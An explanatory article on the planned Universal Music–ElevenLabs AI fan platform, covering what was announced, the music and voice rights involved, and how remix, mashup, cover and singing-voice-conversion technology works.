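# Fan co-creation features of the Universal Music–ElevenLabs AI music platform

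## What Universal and ElevenLabs announced

The Universal Music–ElevenLabs platform is a planned online service on which music fans will use AI to make new audio from existing songs. Universal Music Group, a record company and music publisher, is licensing the music. ElevenLabs, which builds AI models for speech and sound, will launch the service. The companies announced the plan on 10 September 2026, and in early December the platform still had no public name and no launch date.

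Universal is the world's largest music company, and its artists include Taylor Swift and Billie Eilish, according to Nieuws.nl's *Universal Music Group verdient meer aan abonnementen* (2026). It is both a label, which makes and sells recordings, and a publisher, which manages compositions (songs as written works) and collects money for their writers. Recordings brought in about 80% of its revenue and publishing about 15%, according to late-2025 figures in *Universal Music Group shares rise after Q3 beat, new deals announced*. Its catalogue contains more than three million recordings and four million compositions, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Partners with AI-Powered Remix App Hook* (2026).

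Mati Staniszewski, now chief executive, and Piotr Dąbkowski founded ElevenLabs in 2022. The company sells voice and audio models, creative tools and voice agents in more than 70 languages. Investors valued it at $11 billion in February 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs’s $11B valuation is more than twice the size of Suno’s*. Suno, an AI song generator that Universal is suing, reached a valuation of $5.4 billion in June.

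Universal sues some AI companies, as in that case, and licenses its music to others, including ElevenLabs. In 2024 Universal, Sony Music and Warner Music sued both Suno and its rival Udio for copyright infringement. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and licensed it to build a new service on authorised music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *3 things you might have missed from Universal’s Q3 earnings call*. Within about a day it had also announced an alliance with Stability AI on professional music tools and a YouTube licence with "guardrails" around AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG has struck a new YouTube deal that includes ‘guardrails’ around AI*. Licences followed for Spotify's planned AI covers and remixes tool on 21 May 2026 and for the remix app Hook on 19 August. ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix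 Platform* (2026) also lists the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI music company Klay as licensees. Suno is still in court. Eight days after the ElevenLabs announcement, Universal and Sony sued it again, this time over its v6 models, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. The new complaint covers 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). In an interview summarised by Schwarzkopp (2026) in *Lucian Grainge glaubt nicht daran, dass KI echte Musiker:innen ersetzen wird*, Lucian Grainge, Universal's chairman and chief executive, said his conditions for Suno were opt-in, fair pay, and respect for both artists' work and Universal itself. Universal also has a commercial motive for licensing, as Angelo (2026) points out in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered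 music platform*, because a licence turns an AI company from a lawsuit target into a paying customer.

### The agreement and the four fan features

The press release from Universal Music Group (2026) describes a multi-year licensing agreement and a "wider strategic collaboration". It is ElevenLabs' first agreement with a major label, one of the three companies (Universal, Sony and Warner) that dominate recorded music. The fan platform comes first. The companies will also jointly develop AI audio products for artists and songwriters, and they expect to add more products and fan experiences "in the months and years to come". They did not describe the artist tools, so it is unclear whether these will be related to the fan platform or will be something separate, such as studio software for professionals.

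ElevenLabs will launch the platform. According to Staniszewski, Universal contributes its "global community and rights management expertise", and ElevenLabs contributes its models and products. The platform will be separate from ElevenLabs' two existing music products, the Music API for businesses and the ElevenMusic app for original songs.

As for what fans will do there, everything public comes down to one sentence. The platform will offer "new ways to co-create with music from participating artists and songwriters", and the companies then name four features:

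- "remixes"
- "mashups"
- "new track interpretations"
- "personalized vocal experiences"

The companies define none of these terms. In music, a remix usually reworks a recording and a mashup combines parts of two or more, but it is unclear whether fans will make them by moving sliders, typing a request or choosing from a menu that the artist has approved. "New track interpretations" could cover anything from a slower tempo to a complete new performance in another genre. "Personalized vocal experiences" is vaguer still and could mean a birthday greeting in a singer's voice or a duet with the fan.

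The four features follow the word "including", so the finished platform could offer others. The summary line under the headline mentions remixes, mashups and new interpretations but not the vocal feature, which appears only in the body. The copywriter may simply have left it out to save space, but the omission would also be consistent with the vocal feature being less settled than the other three. The law on voices suggests it is probably the hardest of the four to license.

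### What the companies left out

The announcement gives no name, launch date, price or list of countries for the platform. Engadget's *Universal Music Group is collaborating with ElevenLabs* described the software as unnamed and reported finding no release date. Music Business Worldwide called the agreement "global" in its headline, but the companies did not specify a territory for the licence. Even with worldwide rights, a service may open in only one or two countries.

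The companies name no artists in the announcement. They refer throughout to "participating" artists and songwriters but do not explain how anyone comes to participate. Several news reports described participation as "opt in", a term that the announcement does not contain.

Staniszewski said that the companies would ensure that artists and songwriters "are fairly compensated", and both companies endorsed the principle that creators should "share in the value created". Neither company gave a rate or formula, or said what would trigger a payment, such as a subscription, a finished remix or a play of that remix. A multi-year licence between two companies of this size almost certainly contains payment terms, but they are not public.

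The announcement does not make clear whether the platform's AI models were trained only on licensed music. The companies describe the platform as "built on licensed music and artist participation", which could mean that the songs fans rework are licensed, that the models were trained only on licensed songs, or both. The difference matters because an artist might be happy for fans to remix one single but unwilling to have a model trained on a whole catalogue.

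The companies did not say whether fans can download their remixes, post them on social media or put them on streaming services. They also did not say who would own the remixes.

### Where the platform stands in December 2026

Universal and ElevenLabs had not launched the platform, which both Universal's press release and the version on ElevenLabs's site describe as "now in development". Some September coverage gave the impression that the service was already open. The headline of Angelo's article, for instance, uses the word "launch".

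As of 5 December, neither Universal nor ElevenLabs appears to have announced a launch or published any terms. Лубнина (2026) reported on 19 November that there were still no details about the ElevenLabs platform, in *«Еще недавно это звучало бы безумно»*, a commentary for the Russian broadcaster Kommersant FM. Schwarzkopp's (2026) survey of the year in AI music, *Der KI-Round-up*, published on 3 December, opens with the major labels' licences and Spotify's remix tool, which was still in development.

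Universal's other licences give a rough idea of how long the wait could be. Spotify plans to release its tool in the first quarter of 2027, seven to ten months after Universal signed, according to the Financial Times report summarised in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). The newspaper's sources cautioned that the timing was not final. Udio has been slower. When it settled with Universal in October 2025, the plan was to transform its service during 2026, but by Лубнина's account the new version is now due in 2027, at least fourteen months after the settlement. Counting from 10 September 2026, the ElevenLabs platform would open between April and July 2027 at Spotify's pace, and no earlier than November 2027 at Udio's. These dates are closer to a rough check than a forecast, because they rest on only two cases and neither service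 has opened yet.

### One song, three kinds of right

The platform's offerings depend on what Universal can license, which may be less than it seems for any given song. If a songwriter writes a ballad and a singer with a Universal label records it, three separate legal interests apply to that single track.

The recording is the particular performance captured in the studio. The label usually owns the copyright in it or controls it under an exclusive licence from the artist. Universal can then license the recording, subject to any approvals the singer's contract requires. Some artists keep ownership and pay a label only to distribute their records, in which case Universal may need the artist's agreement to offer the recording for any other use. Any feature that reuses the original audio needs the rights to the recording. In the United States, though, the copyright in a recording covers only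 the captured sounds, so another singer can perform the ballad in a near-perfect imitation without infringing it. Lawyers disagree about how far that rule protects imitations made by an AI model that was trained on the recording.

The composition is the melody and the words. The songwriter owns it at first, and usually assigns it to a publisher or appoints one to manage it. Universal can license the ballad's recording because its own label released it, but it can license the composition only if the writer is with its publishing arm. Modern pop songs often have several writers, each with a different publisher, so Universal might control all of a recording but only a third of the composition. Every version of the ballad that keeps its tune or lyrics uses the composition, even if it contains no sound from the original record.

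Universal's licence for Spotify's tool covers both recorded music and publishing, Music Business Worldwide reported, but Spotify still signed a separate deal with Kobalt, a music publisher. Universal and ElevenLabs have not specified which rights the licence for their platform includes. Their repeated mention of songwriters suggests, but does not confirm, that it includes publishing, since songwriters would otherwise have little to share in. Even a licence for everything Universal controls would not cover the parts of songs that other publishers hold.

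Copyright protects a recording of someone singing, but not the sound of the singer's voice. Many US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity, and some expressly extend it to the voice. Elsewhere the protection takes other legal forms and varies in strength. These rights normally belong to the singer, so Universal does not acquire them merely by owning the recording or publishing the song, and can license them only as far as the singer has agreed. Recording contracts often let a label use an artist's name and likeness to promote records. Whether such a clause covers software that sings new words in the artist's voice depends on its wording, and a contract from the 1980s is unlikely to address this use.

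According to the Financial Times, a subscriber might use Spotify's planned features to create a version of a song that sounds as if a different artist were covering it. If a fan did this with the ballad, the imitated artist might own no part of the recording or the composition but would still have a strong reason to want a say.

ElevenLabs licenses famous voices with consent, but it has also faced claims that it used other people's voices without permission. Music Business Worldwide reported that companies can ask to use the voices of more than 25 figures, including the actor Michael Caine, through ElevenLabs' marketplace. In November 2025, the company settled a suit by the voice actors Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, who alleged that it had cloned their voices to make default options on its platform. In May 2026, a group of journalists and voice workers filed a class action in Illinois,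 alleging that ElevenLabs extracted voiceprints (measurements that identify a person by voice) from recordings without notice or consent. That case was still open when Universal and ElevenLabs announced their agreement. Neither dispute involved a song, and a licence from a record label would not have prevented either one.

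## Remixes, mashups and new interpretations

"Remix" and "mashup" have fairly settled meanings in music, while "new track interpretation" has no settled meaning but most likely refers to something close to a cover. If so, the three features differ in how much of the original remains in the fan's version.

A remix keeps part of the original recording. If a producer puts a house beat under the vocal from a ballad, listeners still hear the singer's studio performance.

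A mashup joins parts of two or more recordings. *AutoMashup* (Delabaere, Miqueu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common form in which the isolated vocal of one song plays over the instrumental backing of another.

A new interpretation keeps the composition and replaces the performance. When a band covers a song, the tune and usually the words stay the same, but every sound is new. *SongEcho* (2026), which introduces an AI model for generating covers, defines the task similarly, as changing the style of the whole song while keeping the vocal melody.

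| Feature | What survives | What is new | Rights in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remix | Part of one recording | Beat, backing, effects or structure | That recording and usually its composition |
| Mashup | Parts of two or more recordings | The combination | Each recording and usually each composition |
| New interpretation | The melody and usually the words | The whole performance | The composition |

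The table includes the word "usually" because a fan might take only the drums. A drum track is part of the recording, but it may contain too little melody for a fan who uses it to be using the composition. A mashup of two complete songs involves at least four copyrights, so it requires more consents than the other features.

The difference between a remix and an interpretation matters most when different companies control a song's composition and its recording. Suppose a songwriter with Universal's publishing arm wrote a hit for a singer on a Sony label. Universal could not license a remix, because Sony controls the recording. It could license the composition, which might be enough for a new interpretation. But cover software typically works out the tune by analysing the original recording, and it is unclear whether that step needs the label's permission when the output contains none of the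 recording.

Universal and ElevenLabs have not published how the platform will make any of these versions, but recent research gives a fair idea of what is possible and how good it sounds.

### Separating a recording into stems

A remixer needs the vocal on its own to put a new beat under it. Universal's labels probably have the separate studio tracks for many recent records and could give them to ElevenLabs. For older records, those tracks may no longer exist, in which case software has to separate the finished mix into its parts.

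Separation models learn from songs whose true stems are available. The model estimates each stem from the full mix, and training adjusts it to reduce the difference between the estimates and the true stems. The output is usually four stems: vocals, drums, bass and "other", which covers guitars, keyboards and everything else.

Engineers mostly grade the results by signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), measured in decibels. Roughly:

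$$\text{SDR} = 10\,\log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{energy of the true stem}}{\text{energy of the error}}\right)$$

At 10 dB, the error has a tenth of the energy of the stem. At 20 dB it would have a hundredth.

*Beyond SDR* (Ding, 2026) tested four open separators on 50 songs with known stems. Vocal scores rose from 6.35 dB for Spleeter, a 2019 model, to 8.63 dB for HT-Demucs (2022) and 10.87 dB for SCNet-XL (2024). The error's energy fell from about 23% of the vocal's energy to about 8%. The "other" stem is harder to separate, and the best score for it was 8.12 dB, an error of about 15%.

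The error is easier to hear in some uses of the stem than in others. A fan who turns the drums down a little may hear nothing wrong, because the rest of the song masks the damage, but putting the vocal alone over a sparse new piano part exposes any remaining traces of the old cymbals.

SDR also misses some kinds of damage. On drums, SCNet-XL and BS-Roformer scored within 0.05 dB of each other, but Ding found that BS-Roformer distorted the attack, the sharp first instant of each hit, more than twice as much. Both models left the hits in roughly the right places. Earlier research on rhythm found that the shape of an attack can move the point at which listeners feel the beat by tens of milliseconds, so a drum stem could score well and still have a slightly different groove. Ding measured signals and did not test listeners, so this is only a plausible concern for a remix tool. However, BS-Roformer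 let less of the other instruments leak into the drums. Ding tested no commercial separators, and ElevenLabs could be using something better than any of these four.

### Matching tempo and key

A mashup needs stems from two songs, and the songs will rarely share a tempo or a key. AutoMashup, the open-source system that Delabaere and colleagues built, handles this in a fairly standard way:

1. It separates both songs into stems.
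2. It estimates each song's tempo, beats and key, and finds where the verses and choruses begin.
3. It takes one song as the base and lines up the other with it, verse with verse and chorus with chorus. If a section of the second song is too short, the software repeats it.
4. It changes the second song's tempo and key to match the base.
5. It plays the chosen stems together.

If the base song has a section that the other song lacks, such as a bridge, the base plays alone during that section. It is safer to measure the tempo from the backing than from the vocals, because a pilot study in *MIDI-Informed Singing Accompaniment Generation in a Compositional Song Pipeline* (2026) found that existing beat trackers did not work well on isolated vocals.

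Now suppose a fan wants the vocal from a song at 96 beats per minute (BPM) in A major over the backing of a song at 120 BPM in C major. The vocal has to speed up by a factor of

$$\frac{120}{96} = 1.25$$

Each beat shrinks from 0.625 seconds to 0.5, and a four-minute vocal now lasts 3 minutes 12 seconds. The vocal also has to rise from A to C, which is three semitones. An octave doubles a note's frequency and contains twelve equal semitones, so three semitones multiply every frequency by

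$$2^{3/12} \approx 1.19$$

The A at 440 Hz, for example, becomes a C at about 523 Hz.

The fan cannot get both the right tempo and the right key just by speeding up the vocal. Playing it at 1.25 times its original speed also multiplies its frequencies by 1.25, which raises the pitch by about 3.86 semitones. The singer would end up almost in C sharp major and clash with the band, which is in C.

Software therefore has to control speed and pitch separately. Time-stretching does this by cutting the audio into short overlapping slices and laying them closer together, which shortens the vocal without changing its pitch. In this example, playing the vocal 1.19 times faster puts it in the right key and brings it to about 114 BPM, so time-stretching only has to speed it up by about another 5% to reach 120. If the vocal had to fall by three semitones instead, the slower playback would bring it down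 to about 81 BPM. Time-stretching would then have to speed it up by almost 50%, and the result would be much more likely to sound smeared.

Faster playback raises the resonances of the singer's mouth and throat along with the notes, which produces the chipmunk effect. Better tools change the pitch of the notes and keep the resonances in place. Splitting the tempo change between the two songs also helps. If a 96 BPM vocal and a 120 BPM backing track both move to 108 BPM, the vocal speeds up by 12.5% and the backing slows by 10%.

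Delabaere and colleagues simplified the task by testing only major-key songs within two semitones of C, so no two songs were more than four semitones apart. They did this partly to limit the artefacts that pitch-shifting causes. They also excluded jazz, classical and experimental music. A fan who wants to combine a metal track with a waltz will face a harder task.

Two songs may not sound good together even when their tempo and key match. To choose pairs, AutoMashup can use COCOLA, a model that scores how well two stems fit. But COCOLA has to score every possible pairing of one song's vocal with another's backing, which means 420 combinations for the 21 test songs and would mean about 100 million for 10,000 songs. The team also tried a faster method using CLAP and MERT, two general audio models that turn each stem into a list of numbers that can be compared quickly. This didn't work, as the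 results had almost no correlation with COCOLA's scores (about 0.05 for CLAP and −0.02 for MERT).

They also report that song A's vocal may suit song B's backing better than B's vocal suits A's backing. This asymmetry is less surprising than they suggest, since the two combinations contain entirely different audio. They did not formally test whether COCOLA's scores match listeners' opinions of mashups. For now, letting fans choose the songs, or offering them pairs that a person has checked, seems more likely to work than automatic selection.

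### Generating new audio around an existing track

The methods described so far rearrange existing sound. Generative models can also create new parts to fit a track. Researchers call this "conditioned" generation because the original audio constrains the output. The result can be a remix or a new interpretation, depending on how much of that audio the model keeps.

#### A new backing for an old vocal

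*LaDA-Band* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that keeps a vocal recording and generates a backing track for it. The model represents audio as 25 tokens per second, each drawn from a vocabulary of 16,384 possible sounds, so a four-minute backing track is 6,000 tokens. All of these start blank, and the model uses the vocal's tokens to predict them all at once. It keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, blanks out the others and tries again, 60 times in all. Because it works on the whole song at once, it can fit an early verse to a late chorus, which is difficult for a model that generates tokens in order.

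Seventeen listeners gave the results an average of 3.40 out of 5, against 3.22 for SongEcho and 2.17 for ACE-Step, an open music model. Most of the lead over SongEcho came from sound quality. The two scored almost the same on how well the backing fitted the vocal, at 3.37 and 3.35. The weakest results were in jazz and funk.

These ratings may overstate how well the model would work as a remix tool. In the listening test, it received a sample of real backing music as a guide, whereas a fan might supply only a few words, such as "make it reggae". When the model had only text, its score for rhythmic agreement fell from 82.0 to 60.5 on one set of test songs, but only from 68.2 to 67.1 on another set, of recordings from a mainstream music platform. The second set is closer in kind to Universal's catalogue, but it is hard to know which set better indicates how the model would perform on that catalogue.

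#### One instrument at a time

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes MixAudio, a generator that adds or replaces single stems. A fan could use it to replace only the guitar in a track. It takes two kinds of audio and no text. The "context" is a mix of the stems the user wants to keep, and the "prompt" is a one- or two-second clip of an instrument whose sound the new part should have.

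To check that both inputs affected the output, the team swapped them one at a time. Changing the prompt raised the new stem's similarity in timbre to the replacement clip from 0.63 to 0.89. For comparison, unrelated clips score 0.66, and a stem and its own prompt score 0.92. Changing the context raised the stem's harmonic correlation with the new context from 0.00 to 0.21, about the same as for a normal match, and hardly changed the timbre. ACE-Step copied the prompt's timbre nearly as well, but its output barely followed the context's harmony, which is a serious fault in a guitar part that has to fit someone else's chords.

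MixAudio does not generate vocals, so it could not produce a full cover. But the test suggests that a service could record whose performance shaped the sound of a new part and whose song shaped its chords. Kim and colleagues treat the prompt as a contribution from a recording and the context as a contribution from a composition. They say this division rests on how their model behaves and has no basis in copyright law.

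Judging by their survey, current consumer tools are simpler. Remix Lab, from the streaming service Deezer, applies genre presets to a song, and Hook, the remix app that Universal licensed in August, applies presets to a section of one. Eleven Music, ElevenLabs' own model, can take an existing song as context along with text and lyrics. The platform's remix feature might also offer only presets. Presets limit what fans can make, but an artist can listen to every preset before agreeing to it, which is impossible with open-ended text prompts.

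#### A whole new performance

Generating a cover is harder because the model has to produce a vocal that keeps the tune and lyrics while changing nearly everything else. The SongEcho method extracts the original vocal's pitch over time and gives it to a song generator, along with the lyrics and a description of the new style. The resulting covers mostly preserve the tune but often not the lyrics.

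*MPEcho* (Lee, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) aims to make the sung words more accurate. Its system also detects when each speech sound in the original begins and ends, to within about 33 milliseconds on average, and uses those timings to guide the generator. When both methods were trained on the same Chinese songs, SongEcho got 45.6% of speech sounds wrong and MPEcho 18.7%. About 58% of the sung pitches matched the original with either method. Adjusting how strongly the model followed each input later raised MPEcho's figure to 62%. Twenty-five listeners gave this final version 3.57 out of 5 overall, compared with 2.92 for SongEcho.

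Any fan who knows the song would notice errors in nearly one in five speech sounds. The true rate may be lower, because transcription software counted the errors and may have added some of its own. The team did not report how many mistakes the software makes on real recordings. The system also handles only one singer at a time, so it cannot be used for duets or groups.

There is also a trade-off between staying close to the original and taking on the new style. *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of giving a model the tune. The model followed the original most closely when it received a separate melody for every sung section. It followed the requested style better when it received one melody for all the choruses and one for all the verses. A songwriter might prefer the first method and a fan the second, so the platform's operators will have to decide who chooses.

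All these figures come from research systems. ElevenLabs has far more experience with synthetic voices than most university groups, so its covers could be considerably better, but it has released no test results for the platform.

### Cases on the border

The definitions are easy to apply to a house remix or an acoustic cover, but harder to apply to some other requests fans are likely to make.

#### A shoegaze version with the original vocal

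Shoegaze is a style of rock built on layers of heavily distorted guitar. If a fan turns a pop song into shoegaze but keeps the singer's original vocal, the result is a remix when classified by what it keeps from the original, because the vocal comes from the record. It uses both the recording and the composition. Most people would probably call it a new interpretation because it sounds so different.

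The rights a label licenses can depend on the method the software uses, even when the fan hears little difference. LaDA-Band would keep the original vocal, while SongEcho would generate a new one, producing an interpretation that contains none of the recording. If the new vocal imitates the original singer, the fan may not be able to tell which method was used, but the singer's rights in the voice would then be involved. A label therefore needs to know what the software does, not just what the feature is called, to work out which rights it is licensing.

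#### A cover with changed lyrics

A fan might keep the tune of a love song but rewrite the words for a friend's wedding. This is an interpretation because it is a new performance of the same melody, but it keeps only part of the composition, so the songwriter has more reason to object than with an ordinary cover. In the United States, a performer can record a cover of a released song without the songwriter's permission by paying a set royalty, but the cover may not change the song's basic melody or fundamental character, as new words often will.

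The two jobs also differ technically. MPEcho copies the timing of each speech sound from the original, so new words with a different number of syllables would not fit without new timings. Qwen-Music takes lyrics and melody as separate inputs, which makes rewriting the words much easier. A platform could prevent users from changing lyrics by not including a lyrics field.

#### A slowed-down copy

Fans have long shared slowed versions of popular songs, often with added echo. Playing a 3:20 track at 80% speed lengthens it to 4:10 and lowers its pitch by almost four semitones. The result contains nothing new and doesn't require AI, but it still counts as a minimal remix because it keeps the full recording.

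A slowed copy of a song uses the entire original recording and composition, no matter how little effort it took to make. It is also the version most likely to replace the original in a listener's playlist, because it is the same performance of the same song.

#### A new song in an artist's style

If a fan asks for a gloomy synth ballad in the style of a favourite singer and the software writes a new tune with new words, the result is not a remix, mashup or new interpretation, because it contains no part of an existing recording or composition. Copyright does not generally protect a style. ElevenLabs' ElevenMusic app already generates original songs, so there would be less reason to offer this on a separate platform for reworking existing ones.

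The test of what survives can fail in two ways here. Kim and colleagues point out that a resemblance does not prove that a system used a particular song, because many songs share the same chords and rhythms. A system can also use a record that listeners can't hear in the new song. MixAudio, for example, can take the timbre of a new guitar part from a two-second clip of someone's record and write different notes. Only the system's own log of its inputs would show that it used the record.

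Models can also reproduce songs that nobody gave them as an input. In July 2026 a Munich court held that Suno's v3.5 and v4 models had memorised and reproduced six musical works, in a case brought by GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters. The judgment is not final. Kim and colleagues compared 994 stems generated by MixAudio with its training data and found one that copied a recording from a rights holder missing from the log. They repeated the request eight times, and MixAudio copied the recording every time. One case in 994 is reassuring, but the search covered only melodic instruments and could have missed copies. The team also expects that generating vocals would produce more copied melodies. If a new song contains an old tune, it uses that composition even if the fan didn't intend it to.

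### Spotify's covers and remixes tool

The closest comparison to the platform is Spotify's planned tool, which will also use Universal's music. In May 2026 Spotify announced that it would let fans use generative AI to make "covers and remixes" of songs by participating artists and songwriters. Gizmodo's *The Record Labels Are Done Fighting AI. Now They Want a Cut* described the platform and Spotify's tool as similar.

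Those terms are a little clearer than the ones Universal used with ElevenLabs. "Cover" is an established word for what "new track interpretations" probably means. Spotify did not mention mashups. It may be excluding them because they involve more rights holders, or it may regard them as a type of remix.

The examples that Music Business Worldwide relayed from the Financial Times are harder to classify. A subscriber might turn a folk song into a dance track, which would be a remix if it keeps the original vocal and a cover if the software generates a new one. The other example, a song in an imitation of a singer's voice, is a cover. Spotify has not disclosed the technology behind its tool, so the tool is ambiguous in the same way as the ElevenLabs platform.

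Spotify will sell the tool as a paid add-on to Premium, its ad-free subscription, which had 293 million subscribers in early 2026. The Financial Times reported that Spotify is considering charging $4 to $5 a month on top of the normal price. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and Universal Music Group strike landmark deal* (2026) reported that only people who pay for the add-on will be able to make new versions, but all Spotify users will be able to play them. Spotify is also working on a way to put remixes in playlists and to count their plays toward the original song in its charts.

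That last plan would suit slowed-down copies fairly well. If a million people play the slow version, the original gets the credit and doesn't lose its chart position to a copy of itself. The plan would suit a cover less well if the cover shares only a melody with the record above it in the chart. But Spotify clearly wants the new versions to promote the old ones. In August it signed Merlin, which negotiates licences for independent labels. In Spotify's announcement of the deal, its head of music, Charlie Hellman, promised that "every creation drives listeners back to the original work".

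Spotify also has a head start on ElevenLabs in signing up music. Besides Universal and Merlin, it has agreements with Kobalt and, since 20 October, with Believe, a music company that also owns the self-release service TuneCore. It was still negotiating with Sony and Warner at the end of October. Gustav Söderström, Spotify's co-chief executive, said in August that the company did not need every major label to launch. That is probably right for ordinary remixes, which use one song each, so a missing artist just means fewer songs to choose from. Missing artists would limit mashups more, because if half of all songs were available, only a quarter of the possible pairs would be.

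The tool has not launched. Söderström told analysts in February that the technology was ready but that a "rights framework" was missing. Universal granted a licence in May, but in August Söderström said the next step was still a research preview for a limited group of users. The Financial Times reported that Spotify might unveil the tool around the Grammy Awards on 7 February 2027.

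## Personalized vocal experiences

Universal and ElevenLabs have not defined "personalized vocal experiences". The phrase could describe at least five features, which differ in whose voice the software copies and therefore in who must give consent.

### Five possible readings

| What the fan gets | Whose voice the software copies | Who has to agree to the use of a voice or performance |
|---|---|---|
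| The artist sings the fan's name or words | The artist's | The artist |
| The fan's own voice appears in the song | The fan's, or nobody's | The fan |
| Another participating singer takes over the vocal | The second singer's | The second singer, and arguably the original one |
| The artist sings the song in another language | The artist's | The artist, and any singer who records a guide vocal |
| The artist speaks a personal message | The artist's speaking voice | The artist |

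Every feature here except the spoken message also uses an existing song, so it needs a licence for the composition and often for the recording.

#### A name in the lyrics

A fan called Anna might want to hear her own name in place of "baby" in a ballad's chorus. "Anna" has two syllables and fits the same two notes. "Alexandra" has four, so the software would have to split the notes, and the songwriter might dislike the result. The software would also have to pronounce names like "Siobhan" correctly.

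A service could limit fans to a list of names, and the artist could listen to a few hundred of them before agreeing. With a free text box, the artist would be agreeing to sing sentences that nobody has written yet, and some fans would certainly type insults or political slogans. Filters would catch many of these but not all.

#### The fan's own voice

The simplest version is karaoke, in which Anna sings over the backing track, perhaps as a duet with the original vocal, and the software doesn't copy anyone's voice. In a more ambitious version, the software would model Anna's voice from a short sample and apply it to the star's performance, so that she seems to sing the ballad well even if she can't sing.

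In that case Anna's voice is the one that needs protecting. The service would also have to check that the voice in the sample is hers. Otherwise she could upload an interview with a singer who has refused to take part and use the feature to clone that singer's voice without a license.

#### A different singer

This reading, like the similar use reported for Spotify's tool, depends on two separate permissions, one for fans to rework an artist's songs and one for them to use her voice on other people's songs. An artist might grant either permission without the other. With 100 participating singers, there would be 9,900 pairings of one singer's voice with another's songs, so approving each pairing individually would be tedious.

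The original singer may also have a claim. If the software converts the original vocal, the new voice closely follows that singer's phrasing. Many countries outside the United States give performers a right to object to distortions of their performances that harm their reputation.

#### Another language

In 2024, Universal released a Spanish version of Brenda Lee's "Rockin' Around the Christmas Tree" with Lee's approval. Another singer recorded the Spanish words, and software changed the vocal to sound like Lee as a teenager. Similarly, the actor Matthew McConaughey, an ElevenLabs investor, uses the company's technology for a Spanish audio edition of his newsletter in his own voice, Music Business Worldwide reported.

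A translation is a new set of lyrics, so the songwriters or their publishers would have to allow it. An artist who doesn't speak the language can't easily tell whether the result is good, and would need to rely on someone else's judgment.

#### A spoken message

A birthday greeting in an artist's voice is the closest of the five to what ElevenLabs already sells. But it needs no song, which counts against this reading because Universal Music Group promises new ways to co-create "with music" in its announcement. Universal's catalogue would also add little to a greeting.

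A conversational version of an artist is still hard to rule out. In the announcement, Staniszewski spoke of "interacting with our favorite music and artists". Music Business Worldwide reported that Lucian Grainge, on an earnings call in October 2025, had imagined fans interacting with music through a "highly personalized chatbot". ElevenLabs sells conversational voice agents, so it could build such a feature. But Grainge was speaking almost a year before the ElevenLabs agreement, and Staniszewski was describing AI in general.

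Judging by the wording alone, a feature built around a song is more likely than a greeting. Using the fan's own voice would require the least from artists, so it would be a sensible option to launch first. The finished feature could also combine several of the five options.

### How software copies a singing voice

A voice model is built from recordings of one person, preferably without instruments. If the developer has to separate the vocal from an old mix, any leftover cymbal sound could end up in the model as part of the voice.

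A neural network called a speaker encoder then turns each recording into a list of a few hundred numbers, known as an embedding or voiceprint. During training, the encoder hears many clips of many people. Training adjusts it until two clips of the same person produce similar lists and clips of different people produce dissimilar ones. Developers usually measure the similarity of two lists $a$ and $b$ by the angle between them:

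$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common.

Developers commonly make a usable copy of a voice in one of two ways. A general model, trained on many voices, can use the embedding to imitate the person, which works from a short sample. Alternatively, the developer can continue training the model on a longer set of recordings from one singer, which takes more time but captures more of the singer's habits. ElevenLabs offers a quick service, Instant Voice Cloning, and a more thorough one, Professional Voice Cloning.

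If an artist later withdraws, a company can delete an embedding or a model made for that singer alone. To remove the artist's recordings from a general model trained on thousands of people, it may have to retrain the model.

#### Separating the voice from the performance

Singing voice conversion changes who seems to be singing while keeping the words, melody and timing. A typical system works as follows:

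1. A network derived from speech recognition listens to the original vocal and describes, perhaps 50 times a second, which speech sound the singer is making. Its developers train it to give nearly the same description whoever is singing.
2. A pitch tracker measures the frequency of the note at each moment, including slides and vibrato.
3. The system measures loudness at each moment.
4. A decoder combines all three with the embedding of the new singer and generates the audio.

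In symbols, if $c_t$ is the speech sound at time $t$, $f_t$ the pitch, $\ell_t$ the loudness and $s$ the singer's embedding, the decoder $D$ produces

$$y = D(c_{1:T},\, f_{1:T},\, \ell_{1:T},\, s)$$

There is no need to measure timing separately, because each description applies to a particular instant. If the original singer holds a vowel for two seconds, the description of that vowel lasts two seconds, and the new voice holds the vowel for two seconds too.

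During training, the system takes a recording apart and the decoder tries to rebuild it using the same singer's embedding, $s$, so two people don't need to record the same song. Once the decoder can do this well for many singers, the developer replaces $s$ with someone else's embedding and leaves the rest unchanged.

The main difficulty is that the description of the speech sounds may still contain traces of the original voice. The decoder can learn to use those traces and make little use of $s$, so the result sounds like a blend of two people. Developers deal with this by limiting how much information the description can hold, but if they limit it too much, the words start to slur.

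Singers' ranges also differ. Suppose Anna's brother sings the ballad between 110 and 220 Hz and wants it in the voice of a soprano who sounds best above 220 Hz. The software can double every frequency in $f$, which raises the melody by an octave and keeps it in the key of the backing track. That puts it between 220 and 440 Hz, at the bottom of the soprano's best range. Raising it by fifteen semitones would put it between about 262 and 523 Hz, which might suit the soprano better, but the backing would have to change key too.

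#### How convincing the result is

The Singing Voice Conversion Challenge, in which research teams convert the same recordings and a large online panel judges the results, gives a good idea of progress. In 2023, listeners rated the best system about as natural as real singing, but no system resembled the target singer as closely as genuine recordings did. In 2025, the best systems roughly matched genuine recordings in how closely they resembled the target singer. Teams also had to change the style of singing that year, and they did worse at this. Breathy singing, slides between notes and vibrato were the hardest to reproduce, and the results sounded less natural.

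A fan recognises a favourite singer partly by those habits, but ordinary conversion mostly copies them from whoever performed the original vocal. If Anna's brother sings flat and the software converts his vocal into a famous soprano's voice, the result will also be flat. The contest also used recordings made for research, so conversion may work less well on a vocal that software has extracted from an old record.

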